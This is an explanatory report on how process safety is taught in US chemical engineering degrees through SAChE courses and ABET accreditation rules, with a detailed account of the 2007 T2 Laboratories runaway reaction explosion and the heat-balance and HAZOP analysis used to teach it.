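# The teaching of process safety in chemical engineering degrees through SAChE and the ABET requirement

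## What is process safety, and who decides what chemical engineers learn about it?

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that make or handle chemicals. *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety* (Harding, Harding and Montagna, 2015) lists mechanical failure, faulty operation and runaway reactions (reactions whose own heat speeds them up until nobody can control them) among the usual causes of such accidents. Process safety falls to chemical engineers because they choose the reactions, quantities, temperatures and pressures, and a dangerous choice is much harder to correct once the plant is built.

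For decades, American chemical engineering degrees gave little room to process safety. Since 1992, a program called Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE) has supplied universities with materials for teaching it. ABET, the US body that accredits engineering and computing degrees, has also required the chemical engineering degrees it accredits to cover the hazards of the processes they teach, starting with the accreditation reviews of 2012–13. It is harder to establish whether any of this made engineers more competent or plants safer. The answer bears on whether computer science degrees should have to cover the safety of artificial intelligence.

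### Process, personal and laboratory safety

Personal safety, also called occupational safety, concerns injuries to individual workers, such as a fitter who slips on a wet stair and breaks a wrist. The explosion and fire at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180, were a failure of process safety. *Ten differences between process safety and occupational safety*, a blog post from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), repeats, without endorsing it, the common explanation that too much effort had gone into reducing the many small injuries and too little into preventing rare catastrophes.

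Personal safety and process safety call for different knowledge. Boots and handrails prevent falls in any factory, but preventing an explosion requires understanding the chemicals and operations in a particular plant. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) compared the two for plant workers in *What is "Process Safety"?* (2008), an issue of its monthly one-page safety sheet, the *Process Safety Beacon*. Harding and colleagues quote the *Beacon*: "Good personal safety performance does not ensure good process safety performance."

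Harding and colleagues also give figures that show how easily people can confuse personal safety with process safety. In 2013, US chemical manufacturing had two injuries needing more than first aid per 100 workers, compared with 4.0 in manufacturing as a whole, and 1.4 deaths per 100,000 workers, compared with 2.0. They consider this an excellent safety record, and for personal safety it is a good one. But it is little help in predicting the next explosion, because the injury statistics for a year without a disaster look the same whether the plants were well run or lucky.

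Students meet laboratory safety first, which adds to the confusion. A student who puts on goggles and checks that the gloves will resist the solvent is practising laboratory safety. Process safety deals with questions such as what happens in a full-sized reactor when the cooling pump stops. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 95 institutions in the United States and Canada and found that faculty reported continued confusion between the two. In France, undergraduate safety teaching traditionally meant legal requirements and protective equipment, according to *Promoting safety teaching* (Perrin, Gabas and colleagues, 2018). A department that reports teaching safety may therefore not be teaching process safety.

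### Four methods

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant drawings piece by piece and asks what would happen if flow, temperature or pressure departed from the design. For a feed pipe, the team might consider no flow, too much flow and reverse flow, and identify the causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of the initiating failure by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. For example, if cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve sticks one time in a hundred, the vessel will burst about once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year).

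Inherently safer design removes or reduces a hazard instead of adding equipment to guard against it. Harding and colleagues list its principles as elimination, minimisation, substitution, moderation and simplification. A student might apply them by asking whether a plant could run with a smaller intermediate storage tank, or none.

Pressure relief gives a vessel a way to vent before it bursts, usually through a spring-loaded valve or a thin disc that ruptures at a set pressure. The engineer must size the opening for the worst case, and a runaway reaction can generate gas and vapour far faster than ordinary overheating.

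The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, requires companies that hold highly hazardous chemicals above set quantities to analyse their process hazards using an approved technique, such as HAZOP. The regulation does not require universities to teach HAZOP.

### Who has a say

Four bodies influence what students learn, and their powers differ a good deal.

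AIChE, the professional society, proposes the accreditation rules for its own discipline. Its Education and Accreditation Committee drafts the "program criteria", the part of ABET's rules that applies only to chemical engineering and similarly named degrees. According to AIChE's committee manual (2018), a draft goes from the committee to an internal council, then to AIChE's board, and then to ABET, which has its own approvals and a public comment period. A revision is now going through this process. ABET's engineering delegates released ABET's *Proposed Program Criteria* (2025) for chemical engineering in October 2025 and took comments until June 2026. The draft, which would first apply in the 2027–28 reviews, keeps the requirement to cover hazards.

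AIChE formally only proposes the criteria for chemical engineering programs, but it also influences accreditation decisions. The committee that drafts the criteria also chooses the program evaluators, the volunteers who visit chemical engineering departments. In 2018, eight of its members sat on the ABET commission that decides engineering cases. Each July, the committee reviews the recommended decision on every chemical engineering program. When it disagrees, its members on the commission try to persuade the visiting team's chair.

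The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) writes guidance. Hendershot's *History of Process Safety and Loss Prevention* recounts how AIChE formed it as an industry alliance after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India. SAChE was one of its early activities. Most CCPS books and guidelines are written for practising engineers and are above the level of a typical undergraduate. Departments do not have to adopt them or SAChE's materials.

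ABET, a federation of professional societies that includes AIChE, accredits degree programs. It is the only one of the four organizations that can withhold something a department wants, because it can deny accreditation.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and recommends ways to prevent more. It is a federal agency but not a regulator, and it issues no citations, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026). In January 2026, the Pennsylvania news outlet TribLive reported that the board had just over 40 staff and that companies tend to follow its guidance even though it cannot enforce it. Government agencies can be slower to act. When the board renewed a warning in November 2026 about equipment for shutting off leaks remotely, its recommendations to OSHA and the Environmental Protection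 Agency had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

The Chemical Safety Board's survival is uncertain from year to year. OPB (2026) reported that President Trump's proposed budget for the year from October 2026 was a sixth attempt to end the board's funding. Congress had granted none of the previous five, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). Yet this small agency started the change in the accreditation rules. Although it could not order AIChE or ABET to act, it recommended after a fatal explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida that AIChE work with ABET to include reactive hazards in the chemical engineering degree. A reactive hazard is the danger that a reaction releases heat or gas faster than the equipment can remove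 it.

The department makes most of the detailed decisions. The general curriculum rules in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) list subject areas but do not specify courses. The faculty decide how many hours to spend on hazards, which course covers them, and who teaches them.

### What accreditation is

Accreditation is a periodic check that a degree program meets a defined standard. In the United States, it is voluntary and carried out by non-governmental bodies with volunteer reviewers from universities and industry, according to ABET's *What Is Accreditation?* ABET reviews a program only when the institution asks in writing.

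The program first writes a self-study report explaining how it meets each criterion. A team made up of a chair and usually one evaluator for each program then visits, normally for three days. The team interviews faculty and students, looks at graded student work, and checks that the curriculum covers the topics the criteria require. The process typically takes 18 months, and an accredited program has a full review at least every six years.

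ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027* describes the criteria as minimum standards that give no basis for ranking, so a program is either accredited or not. ABET publishes whether a program is accredited but keeps its correspondence with the institution confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the evaluator had doubts about how an accredited chemical engineering degree covers hazards.

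ABET accredits programs and does not examine their graduates. An accredited degree therefore shows that its holder completed a curriculum that met the minimum requirements, but not that they can run a hazard and operability study (HAZOP).

The law doesn't require accreditation, but departments seek it because an unaccredited degree puts their students at a disadvantage. The most concrete example is licensing. In most states, according to AIChE's *ABET Accreditation*, a graduate of an accredited program can seek a professional engineer's licence after four years of supervised work, while others generally need eight to ten unless an official evaluation finds their education equivalent. Naval Postgraduate School's *Specialized Accreditation* notes that employers use accreditation as a sign that recruits are well prepared, and that students use it to choose a program. A department that gave it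 up would therefore have to explain why to applicants. Accreditation also helps graduates abroad. *What is ABET?*, from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez, mentions the Washington Accord, an agreement under which accrediting bodies in different countries recognise one another's engineering degrees.

### How deeply students learn

Two departments can both cover pressure relief but expect very different levels of understanding from their students. Ford and colleagues therefore asked each department for the highest level it expected on ten topics in process safety and nine in the management of risk. They took the levels from Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used ranking of educational goals, and grouped them into three bands: remember and understand, apply and analyse, and evaluate and create. Departments could also answer that they expected no understanding of a topic.

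At the level of remembering and understanding, a student can explain what a pressure relief valve is for. At the level of applying and analysing, the student can work out what size of valve a given vessel needs. At the level of evaluating and creating, the student can design the relief system for a new reactor or find a flaw in someone else's design.

A lower band is sometimes the right target. *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs* (Ford, Aurand and colleagues, 2024) reports a discussion at an AIChE meeting in which teachers said that graduates should recognise when a vessel needs relief but need not know how to size the valve, since industry will train them in the specifics. Perrin and colleagues use a similar scale for French students, running from superficial awareness, through enough understanding to work with experts, to full expertise. They judge that a student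 who attends all the compulsory courses at the two schools they describe can, at best, discuss safety with experts.

The American bands record what faculty said they expected of students. Ford and colleagues did not test whether students met those expectations, which limits the bands' use as evidence.

### From a curriculum to fewer accidents

People who argue for teaching process safety tend not to distinguish between four claims: a topic appears in a curriculum, students learn it, they later make better decisions at work, and fewer accidents follow. Because evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, the later sections cover them separately, in that order.

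ABET has separate terms for the first three. The curriculum is what a program must contain, and it includes the requirement on hazards. "Student outcomes" are what students should know and be able to do by graduation, and "program educational objectives" are what graduates should attain within a few years of it. ABET has no term for accidents avoided, as might be expected of a body that reviews degrees.

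Each step can fail on its own. One teacher told Ford and colleagues that students often cannot think of a single way for flow in a pipe to reverse, partly because the fluid theory they have studied does not cover how that might happen. Those students would miss the hazard in a HAZOP despite having had the lectures. Another teacher doubted that a university course could teach plant operations credibly, since students learn to operate a plant by working in one.

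Engineers also can't always act on what they know. An engineer who finds by LOPA that a reactor needs a second safeguard still has to persuade a manager to pay for it, and may have inherited a design with no good place for it. Accident counts are an even less direct measure of teaching. Major accidents are rare and depend on maintenance, the age of equipment, regulation and chance as well as on what engineers know. Better engineering decisions could therefore take many years to affect the totals, which could also fall for reasons unrelated to universities.

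## What does SAChE provide, and how has it changed?

SAChE began by supplying professors with material for their lectures. Its main product today is a set of online courses that students take on their own, each ending in a certificate. It also runs workshops for professors, which began before the program was called SAChE.

### Why the program has two starting dates

AIChE founded CCPS on March 25, 1985, less than four months after the gas release at Bhopal killed more than 3,000 people (AIChE, *CCPS Celebrates 40 Years at Global Congress on Process Safety*, 2025). That summer Daniel Crowl, who taught chemical engineering at Wayne State University, took a job at the chemical company BASF, where he saw how much time engineers in industry had to spend on process safety. The University of Utah quotes him as saying, "There was a major deficiency in chemical engineering education on process safety."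 He and a BASF colleague, Joseph Louvar, decided to write teaching material.

The first results took a few years. Ford and colleagues, including Crowl, date the first workshops for professors to 1989. In 1990 a CCPS committee on undergraduate education published a book of safety homework problems for courses throughout the degree, and gave away both the students' copies and the professors' solutions. Crowl and Louvar published the first edition of their textbook, *Chemical Process Safety: Fundamentals with Applications*, the same year. Industry already had plenty of reference works, but none suited undergraduates.

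A professor could use one problem from the CCPS book in a thermodynamics course, whereas Crowl and Louvar's textbook could support a whole course on process safety. Of the 38 departments that used a textbook in a required process safety course in 2023, 89% used Crowl and Louvar, by then in its fourth edition.

CCPS formed SAChE in 1992, the year AIChE gives for its charter. Yet Louvar wrote in *Safety and Chemical Engineering Education* that CCPS started its SAChE efforts in 1985. Scott Berger, then head of CCPS, also said that the program had produced lectures and teaching materials since 1985, according to ISHN's *Chemical engineers institute ready to bolster reactive chemical safety education for students* (2009). The likeliest explanation is that Louvar and Berger counted from the founding of CCPS, while AIChE counts from the year CCPS set up a program with that name and with universities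 as members. The earliest teaching activity in Ford and colleagues' timeline is the 1989 workshops, so the first few years probably produced little that a student would have seen.

SAChE started with 37 member institutions and grew to more than 100. It developed 70 modules for them, most of them slide presentations and quizzes that a professor could use in class. Some modules supported a standard course in the degree. Others covered one topic, such as static electricity, or the history of one accident.

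### Small doses

Louvar, who was CCPS's staff consultant for SAChE, also explained the theory of learning behind it. He thought that students who meet safety in small amounts throughout their education will make it part of how they think, first as students and then as professionals. He called the result a "safety culture", and expected it to motivate engineers to design, install and manage safe plants. He left detailed training on particular topics to employers, and argued that it would work much better on recruits who were already in the habit of thinking about safety.

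If Louvar was right, a department does not need a separate course. Students in a material and energy balances class can calculate how quickly a tank overflows when somebody leaves the inlet open, and learn about the balance and the hazard in the same exercise. This suits departments with no room for anything new. *Addressing Educational Gaps for Process Safety in Both Academia and Industry*, a 2013 conference abstract, lists the "already overloaded" curriculum among the SAChE committee's challenges. His theory also sets a modest standard for success, since a graduate who habitually asks what could go wrong has met the aim even if they cannot yet size a relief valve.

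Louvar gave weak evidence for his claim that 23 years of work were giving "a significant number" of students and young engineers an interest in process safety and some knowledge of it. In support, he listed the program's workshops, online materials, certificates, and prizes in AIChE's student design competition ($200 for an individual and $300 for a team that best applied the principles of process safety). He did not compare students who had received the small doses with students who had not, and he gave no figures on how graduates behaved at work.

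Louvar also wrote that large chemical plant accidents were still increasing every year, and gave this as a reason to teach more. The increase is no evidence that the teaching had worked and only weak evidence that it had failed, because he blamed the complexity of processes, the age of existing plants and the size of newer ones, which professors don't control. He is the best authority on what SAChE was trying to do, but his account doesn't show whether it succeeded.

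### Workshops for professors

The theory depends on professors who can bring up a hazard in the middle of a lecture on something else, but many professors have never worked in a chemical plant. "They come directly from academia into a teaching role," Anil Gokhale of CCPS said in AIChE's January 2022 article *SAChE Celebrates 30 Years of Advancing Safety Education*. In a survey of AIChE magazine readers reported in the same article, only 32% thought their undergraduate instructors had been competent to teach industrial process safety. Those readers graduated over several decades, so the figure describes past professors better than current ones.

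A company hosts each workshop at one of its plants. Louvar described an annual workshop for 25 professors that included talks by process safety experts and plant tours with people who worked there. The professors paid for their travel, and CCPS and industry paid for food and lodging. The terms were the same for the 2022 workshops, according to AIChE's *Undergraduate Process Safety Learning Initiative*. Gokhale said the workshops show professors how to fit process safety into courses they already teach, such as thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, rather than try to give them advanced knowledge.

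AIChE's *Safety and Ethical Practice* reports that the program has reached 952 professors since a fundraising campaign began in 2015. At the earlier rate of 25 a year, that would have taken almost four decades, so the pace has risen a good deal since Louvar wrote. During the pandemic, CCPS held the workshops online, which brought in professors from other countries.

AIChE's count of the professors who attended doesn't show how many of them later changed their courses. Ford and colleagues report Crowl's view that professors' comments about the difficulty of staffing a process safety course have not changed since 1990, although far more material and training are now available.

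### How a student earns a certificate

In 2007 SAChE began to offer certificates directly to students. The Chemical Safety Board later recommended that AIChE tell all its student members about the scheme.

To earn a certificate, a student chose a topic, worked through the SAChE materials for it online, and then took an online test on them. AIChE issued a certificate to everyone who passed. Louvar advised students to list the certificates on their résumés because he expected employers to value them.

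By 2012 students could earn certificates in eight areas, including runaway reactions, chemical reactivity hazards, dust explosions and inherently safer design. According to AIChE's student leaflet *The Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE) Certificate Program* (2012), anyone could read the modules for free, but only student members of AIChE could take the quizzes. Membership was free for undergraduates taking at least one chemical engineering course at a US or Canadian university, and corporate sponsors supported the program. SAChE courses are still free for students and professors, and AIChE also sells them to working engineers as refreshers.

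AIChE's *Runaway Reactions* shows what one of the older certificates involved. The student studied material from the Chemical Safety Board and two presentations, one about the rupture of a nitroaniline reactor and the other about testing a reaction experimentally and sizing a vent for it. The student then took a 35-question quiz. AIChE estimated that all of this would take four hours.

AIChE was fairly careful about what a pass proved. The leaflet told students that completing a module "displays knowledge of the material presented", and the sample certificate printed with it was a record of attendance. Universities have sometimes put it more strongly. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Undergraduate Student Resources* describes the certificate as one for students who "demonstrate proficiency" in the training modules. That wording still refers only to proficiency in the modules, but an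 employer could easily take it to mean proficiency in process safety.

### The present courses

By 2022 SAChE had replaced the old modules with 36 online courses: five at Level 1 (basic), eleven at Level 2 (intermediate) and twenty at Level 3 (advanced). An undated list from AIChE matches 34 courses to the parts of a chemical engineering degree where a professor might assign them. The topics range from hazard recognition and laboratory safety to dust explosions, human factors and the siting of buildings near a plant. AIChE recommends that every student complete one group of courses at the start of the degree and another before graduation. In December 2025 it moved the courses to a new online system, and AIChE's *Common Chemicals and Their Major Hazards* warned students that they would have to restart any course they had not finished.

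Most students take the easier courses. Ford and colleagues found that the five Level 1 courses accounted for 36% of all completions in 2022. Another 45% came from the eleven Level 2 courses and two popular Level 3 courses, on inherently safer design and LOPA. The other eighteen Level 3 courses, half the catalogue, made up only 19%.

The course on chemical reactivity is a good example of the middle level. According to AIChE's *Chemical Reactivity Hazards*, it takes two and a half hours and is for undergraduates in the later years who have already met some process safety. It aims to teach them to spot where an uncontrolled reaction might happen, and has three units:

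- In the first, students learn about three major accidents that involved uncontrolled reactions, and what counts as a chemical reactivity hazard.
- The second covers the ways in which such reactions lead to accidents, and the places and situations where the hazard may exist.
- In the third, students use a compatibility matrix and match each kind of hazard with measures that contain or control it.

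A compatibility matrix is a grid with the same chemicals listed along the top and down the side. Each cell shows whether that pair is dangerous to mix. A student who looks up household bleach and an acid, for example, will find a warning that the two give off chlorine gas. Engineers use these grids to decide which chemicals they can store together and to work out what might happen if a delivery driver connects a hose to the wrong tank.

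AIChE lists six learning objectives for the course. Five are to describe, define, characterise, identify or match something, and the sixth is to use the matrix. On the scale Ford and colleagues used for their survey, most of these objectives fall in the lowest band, remembering and understanding, with a little application. AIChE awards a certificate of completion, but its course description gives no pass mark or sample questions, so an outsider can't judge how hard the assessment is.

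Students who want more can take AIChE's *Reactor Runaway and Overpressure Protection*, an advanced three-and-a-half-hour course that builds on the reactivity course. It begins with accidents and their common causes. Students then learn about reactor calorimetry, which measures the heat a reaction gives off, and use calorimetry data to characterise a reaction. The third unit covers ways to eliminate or prevent the hazard through inherently safer options and layers of protection.

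The last unit covers pressure relief. Students learn to classify what the relief device will have to discharge, because a frothing mixture of liquid and gas generally needs a larger opening than gas alone. They still only have to describe the general process of designing a relief valve for a runaway reaction, not design one. AIChE says the course gives a baseline for those who want to study the subject further. If the pattern of 2022 still holds, few students get this far.

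### The Undergraduate Process Safety Learning Initiative

The online courses came out of a campaign that began when industry representatives on CCPS's advisory board complained that new recruits knew too little about process safety and that most professors lacked the industrial experience to teach it. According to AIChE, only a few hundred students a year were taking SAChE courses at the time. In 2016 the AIChE Foundation, the society's fundraising arm, launched the Undergraduate Process Safety Learning Initiative to rebuild the courses, train more professors and teach students directly.

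AIChE's stated goal is for 100% of graduating chemical engineers to pass "the required SAChE certificates" and to demonstrate "a certain level of training in process safety". The statement does not specify which certificates are required or what level of training is meant, so it is hard to say what would count as reaching the goal.

Companies and individual donors fund this work. Chevron gave the first money to rebuild the courses, and Dow was among the companies that supported the Initiative's launch. The chemical company WACKER made a multi-year commitment and called process safety an area of instruction "underdeveloped in most chemical engineering curricula". The Initiative was the first program to receive money from Doing a World of Good, a campaign that the AIChE Foundation launched with a target of $15 million (AIChE Foundation, 2025). By December 2024 the campaign had raised more than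 $64 million (The Manila Times, 2024), which also supports other causes, including research and efforts to attract students to the profession.

The new element was the student bootcamp, usually two days on a university campus with instructors from industry. Students find the hazards in a series of problems and work out how to reduce the risks. AIChE had held 32 bootcamps for more than 1,000 students by January 2022. US universities awarded at least 8,697 bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering in 2022 alone, so the bootcamps have reached only a small minority of students.

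The certificates have spread much further. AIChE reported more than 216,000 in January 2022 and, by about spring 2024, a total of 318,464 since 2015, an increase of roughly 45,000 a year. Over about the same period, the number of participating universities rose from 765 to 831. Before 2016 the program had a few hundred students a year. Making the courses free, interactive and available online very likely contributed a lot to the growth.

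These totals count certificates, though, and one student can earn many. Mississippi State University's *CHE Students Complete SACHE Certificates* (2013) reports that 75 students completed 582 modules in one academic year, or nearly eight each. At that rate, 318,464 certificates would represent about 41,000 people worldwide. One department's figures from before the redesign are a weak basis for this estimate, but the number of students must be well below the number of certificates.

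AIChE's totals don't include the share of each year's graduates who hold the certificates, the one figure that would measure progress towards the goal. North America is certainly some way from reaching it. More than a third of the departments that answered Ford and colleagues in 2023 required no SAChE courses.

### What an online quiz can certify

Passing a quiz soon after studying the slides shows that a student can remember what was on them. At work, nobody tells the engineer that there is a hazard to find. An engineer who knows that a reactor can run away when its cooling fails might still look over a drawing without asking what happens if the cooling pump stops. The quiz is also a poor test of whether students think of safety unprompted, the habit Louvar hoped to form, because every question prompts them to think of it.

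SAChE responds that its certificates were always meant only as a foundation. Louvar left detailed training to employers from the start. AIChE took a similar position in 2022, when it announced plans for a separate program for engineers in their first eight years of work. It explained that these engineers might have learned what process safety is from SAChE, but the new program would teach them in depth how to do the job.

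This is a reasonable defence of the courses, and in making it AIChE concedes the objection to the certificates. An employer who sees a certificate on a résumé learns that the applicant has been introduced to the subject, but still has to find out whether they can apply it. AIChE claims more in its fundraising. In its 2025 report, the Foundation credits the Initiative with helping to give students "the knowledge to minimize incidents".

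Some programs add practice to the quizzes, as the bootcamps do for the students who attend. The University of Texas at Austin has built its own safety certificate around SAChE's courses. Its *New Safety Certificate Program Launches* describes practical demonstrations that students complete alongside 34.5 hours of online work. Such a certificate can show more than recall if someone watches the students do the tasks and is willing to fail them.

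In their 2024 analysis, Ford and colleagues found that departments that require SAChE modules are more likely to expect a higher level of understanding from their students than departments that don't. The modules may cover the basics and free class time for harder work, but it is at least as likely that departments that care about process safety both assign the modules and expect more. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

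## What happened at T2 Laboratories, and would a better-taught engineer have prevented it?

On December 19, 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a 12-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a gasoline additive. The explosion killed four people, injured 32 and had the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The Chemical Safety Board concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that T2 had not recognised that its reaction could run away. The board blamed this partly on university teaching and addressed its recommendations to AIChE and ABET.

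There is strong evidence that T2 misunderstood its own process. It is harder to show that better teaching would have prevented the accident, because T2 also failed to act on several warnings that an engineer could have noticed without a course in process safety.

### Batch 175

T2's additive, methylcyclopentadienyl manganese tricarbonyl (MCMT), raises the octane rating of gasoline. The company made it in three steps in a single 2,450-gallon reactor, and the accident happened during the first step. An operator ran the process from a control room 50 feet away.

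He began the company's 175th batch at about 7:30 in the morning. Once the liquids were in the reactor, another worker loaded blocks of sodium metal by hand and sealed the reactor. Heating began at about 11:00. The sodium melted at 210°F (99°C), and the operator started the mixer. At about 300°F (149°C) he turned off the heat, because the reaction was now producing enough heat itself. At about 360°F (182°C) he started the cooling by letting water into a jacket around the reactor, where it boiled and carried heat away as steam. Investigators think he did all of this as usual, but the temperature kept rising.

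At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague telephone the two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, who were off site. The chemical engineer went to the control room and then out to the reactor, where he told a worker that he expected a fire and waved people away. He then returned to the control room. At 1:33 the reactor burst. He and the operator died in the control room, and two other workers died as they were leaving the reactor area.

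Of the injured, 28 worked at neighbouring businesses. The blast also destroyed a trucking company's office trailer 250 feet from the reactor. The trailer was empty only because the staff had gone home early for the holiday.

Investigators ruled out contamination, wrong quantities and too much heating, which left insufficient cooling as the only credible cause. They never found out which part of the cooling system failed. City water reached the jacket through a single supply with no connected backup, so one stuck valve or blocked pipe could stop the cooling.

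### The wanted reaction and the unwanted one

In the first step, molten sodium reacted with a liquid, methylcyclopentadiene. The reaction produced the compound needed for the second step, along with hydrogen gas and heat. Hot sodium also reacts with diglyme, the solvent in the reactor, though T2 expected the solvent to be inert.

The Chemical Safety Board had a laboratory test about 50 grams of T2's recipe in sealed cells. The intended reaction began at about 350°F (177°C). Above 390°F (199°C), the sodium began to react with the solvent. At its peak, this second reaction raised the temperature by 2,340°F (1,300°C) a minute and the pressure by 32,000 pounds per square inch a minute, and the cells burst.

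Three professors turned the accident into a classroom problem, which Willey, Fogler and Cutlip (2010), in *The Integration of Process Safety Into a Chemical Reaction Engineering Course*, presented to AIChE. The same three produced a student version, Willey, Cutlip and Fogler's *Safety Module 1* (2021). The University of Michigan's *Lecture 25* gives the model's two reactions and the heat that each releases:

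- Wanted: methylcyclopentadiene + sodium → sodium methylcyclopentadiene + ½ hydrogen, releasing 45,400 joules per mole.
- Unwanted: diglyme → 3 hydrogen + other products, releasing 320,000 joules per mole.

Per mole, the unwanted reaction therefore gives off about seven times as much heat and six times as much gas as the intended one. In the model, warming the whole batch by 1°C takes 12.6 million joules, which is the heat released when about 22 kg of methylcyclopentadiene or about 5 kg of diglyme reacts.

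By these figures, if cooling stopped at 182°C, only about 370 kg of methylcyclopentadiene had to react to heat the batch to 199°C, where the second reaction began. The reactor held more than six tons of material.

T2 had never seen the second reaction in its laboratory. The owner who was a chemist had made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, but he reported that none went above 380°F (193°C), 10°F below the temperature at which the Chemical Safety Board found the second reaction. He was trying to establish the chemistry and get the best yield, which did not require hotter tests.

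The small reactor also misled him about the intended reaction. It sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling, so T2 was surprised when the first full-sized batch overheated. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, warns in *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* that cooling may become inadequate as the scale increases, because a larger vessel has less surface for each litre it holds. T2's full-sized reactor had more than 9,000 times the volume of the small glass one, so if the two were the same shape, it had about one twenty-first of the surface per litre.

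Published sources would have helped T2 only if somebody had known what to look for. The company worked mainly from old patents, which describe how to make a product but generally leave out the hazards. However, a 1960 patent listed by the Chemical Safety Board suggests that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's working temperature.

Chemists also have a rule of thumb that a batch reaction should stay at least 100°C below the temperature at which a known runaway begins, according to the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading*. The board put T2's margin at about 22°C. To follow the rule, T2 would have had to run the process at about 100°C, where sodium has only just melted, and would probably have needed another solvent.

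### The heat balance

Whether a batch reactor gets hotter depends on two rates, the heat that the reaction generates (*Qg*) and the heat that the cooling removes (*Qr*):

*dT/dt = (Qg − Qr) / C*

The left side is the rate at which the temperature *T* changes, and *C* is the heat needed to warm the contents by one degree. The contents warm up whenever *Qg* is larger than *Qr*.

Heat removal depends on how much hotter the reactor is than its coolant:

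*Qr = UA(T − Ta)*

*Ta* is the coolant temperature, *A* is the area of the cooling surface, and *U* measures how easily heat passes through it. Doubling the temperature difference doubles the heat removed, so a graph of *Qr* against temperature is a straight line.

Heat generation is proportional to the reaction rate, which contains the factor *e^(−E/RT)*. Here *E* is the activation energy, which measures how sensitive the reaction is to temperature, *R* is the gas constant, and *T* is now the absolute temperature. The graph of *Qg* therefore curves upward. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains thermal runaway by the fact that heat removal rises linearly with temperature while heat production rises exponentially.

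Above some temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than even full cooling can remove it, and the gap widens as the temperature rises until the reactants run out or the vessel bursts.

*Lecture 25* works through the numbers for an earlier explosion at the chemical company Monsanto, in the nitroaniline reactor that students also met in SAChE's certificate on runaway reactions. The cooling failed for ten minutes and then came back:

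| | When cooling failed | Ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 175°C | 195°C |
| Heat generated (kcal per minute) | 3,850 | 6,591 |
| Most heat the cooling could remove (kcal per minute) | 5,378 | 6,093 |

A 20°C rise increased the heat generated (*Qg*) by 71% but the maximum cooling (the maximum *Qr*) by only 13%. Before the failure, the cooling had spare capacity. Afterwards, the reactor kept warming even with the cooling fully restored, at first by only 0.2°C a minute, and exploded about an hour and a half later. A University of Michigan (2021) module on the same accident gives operators the rule that a temperature controller can hold the reactor only while *Qg* stays below the maximum *Qr*.

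In their T2 exercise, Willey and colleagues have students set *UA* to zero, representing a complete loss of cooling, and plot the temperature and pressure. Students then look for the smallest *UA* that would have kept the solvent from decomposing. The exercise puts the start of decomposition at 490 K (217°C), higher than the 199°C from the board's tests, so its answers are only approximate. *Kinetic Analysis of the Runaway Reaction Using Diglyme As a Solvent* describes fitting a similar model to temperature records from the board's experiments. A model built that way can be used to teach how the runaway developed, but not to check the board's explanation independently.

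T2 could also have lost cooling capacity gradually. Mineral deposits inside a jacket lower the heat transfer coefficient, *U*, and IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar* lists such fouling as one way a reactor can reach its critical point. T2 boiled city water in its jacket, and at the board's public meeting an audience member pointed out that the local water was very hard. Investigators had no evidence that T2 had ever cleaned scale out of the jacket, but the explosion might have knocked off any that was there.

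Increasing the batch size also reduced the safety margin. In July 2005, starting with Batch 42, T2 put a third more material into the same reactor. A batch could then release a third more heat, but the water supply and vents were unchanged.

### Why the rupture disk opened too late

T2's emergency pressure relief was a four-inch rupture disk that burst at 400 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The reactor normally ran at 50 psig during the first step.

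By the time the pressure reached 400 psig, the solvent reaction was under way. Witnesses heard a sound like a jet engine as gas rushed out of the vent, but the reaction made gas faster than the vent could release it. The vessel reached about 5,000 psi and burst less than ten seconds after the vent opened. Robert Hall, who led the investigation, said at the Chemical Safety Board's public meeting that no rupture disk set to open at 400 psig would have been big enough (*T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire*, transcript, 2009).

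A disk set at 75 psig would have opened earlier, while only the intended reaction was running. The sudden drop in pressure would have made the hot liquid boil, as an overheated car radiator does when the cap is removed. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat, and the vapour would have carried methylcyclopentadiene and diglyme out of the reactor, leaving less material to react. According to Hall, a disk about the size of T2's would have protected the vessel at this setting.

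The Monsanto figures show how powerful this kind of cooling is. That reactor's disk failed to open when it should have. According to *Lecture 25*, if it had opened, the escaping vapour would have removed about 449,000 kcal a minute, while the reaction was generating 27,460.

T2's owner had sized the disk for the hydrogen the process gave off in normal operation. Hall understood that T2 had also considered the vessel's pressure rating and the pressures it wanted for all three steps, although this was second-hand because the people who did the work had died. All three steps ran in the same reactor, so a 75 psig disk might have required changes to the later steps. But the investigators found no sign that anyone at T2 had considered a runaway reaction when choosing the disk.

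### One line of a HAZOP

Willey and colleagues give students a partly completed HAZOP table for T2's reactor. One line begins with the deviation "less or no cooling water to the jacket" and leaves the other columns blank. The investigators' findings are enough to complete it:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Less or no cooling water to the jacket |
| Causes | Supply valve stuck closed; drain valve stuck open; blocked pipe; loss of the air supply that moves the valves |
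| Consequences | Temperature passes 390°F; sodium reacts with the solvent; vessel bursts |
| Safeguards | Rupture disk, which opens too late; spare water in a tank, which nobody has connected |
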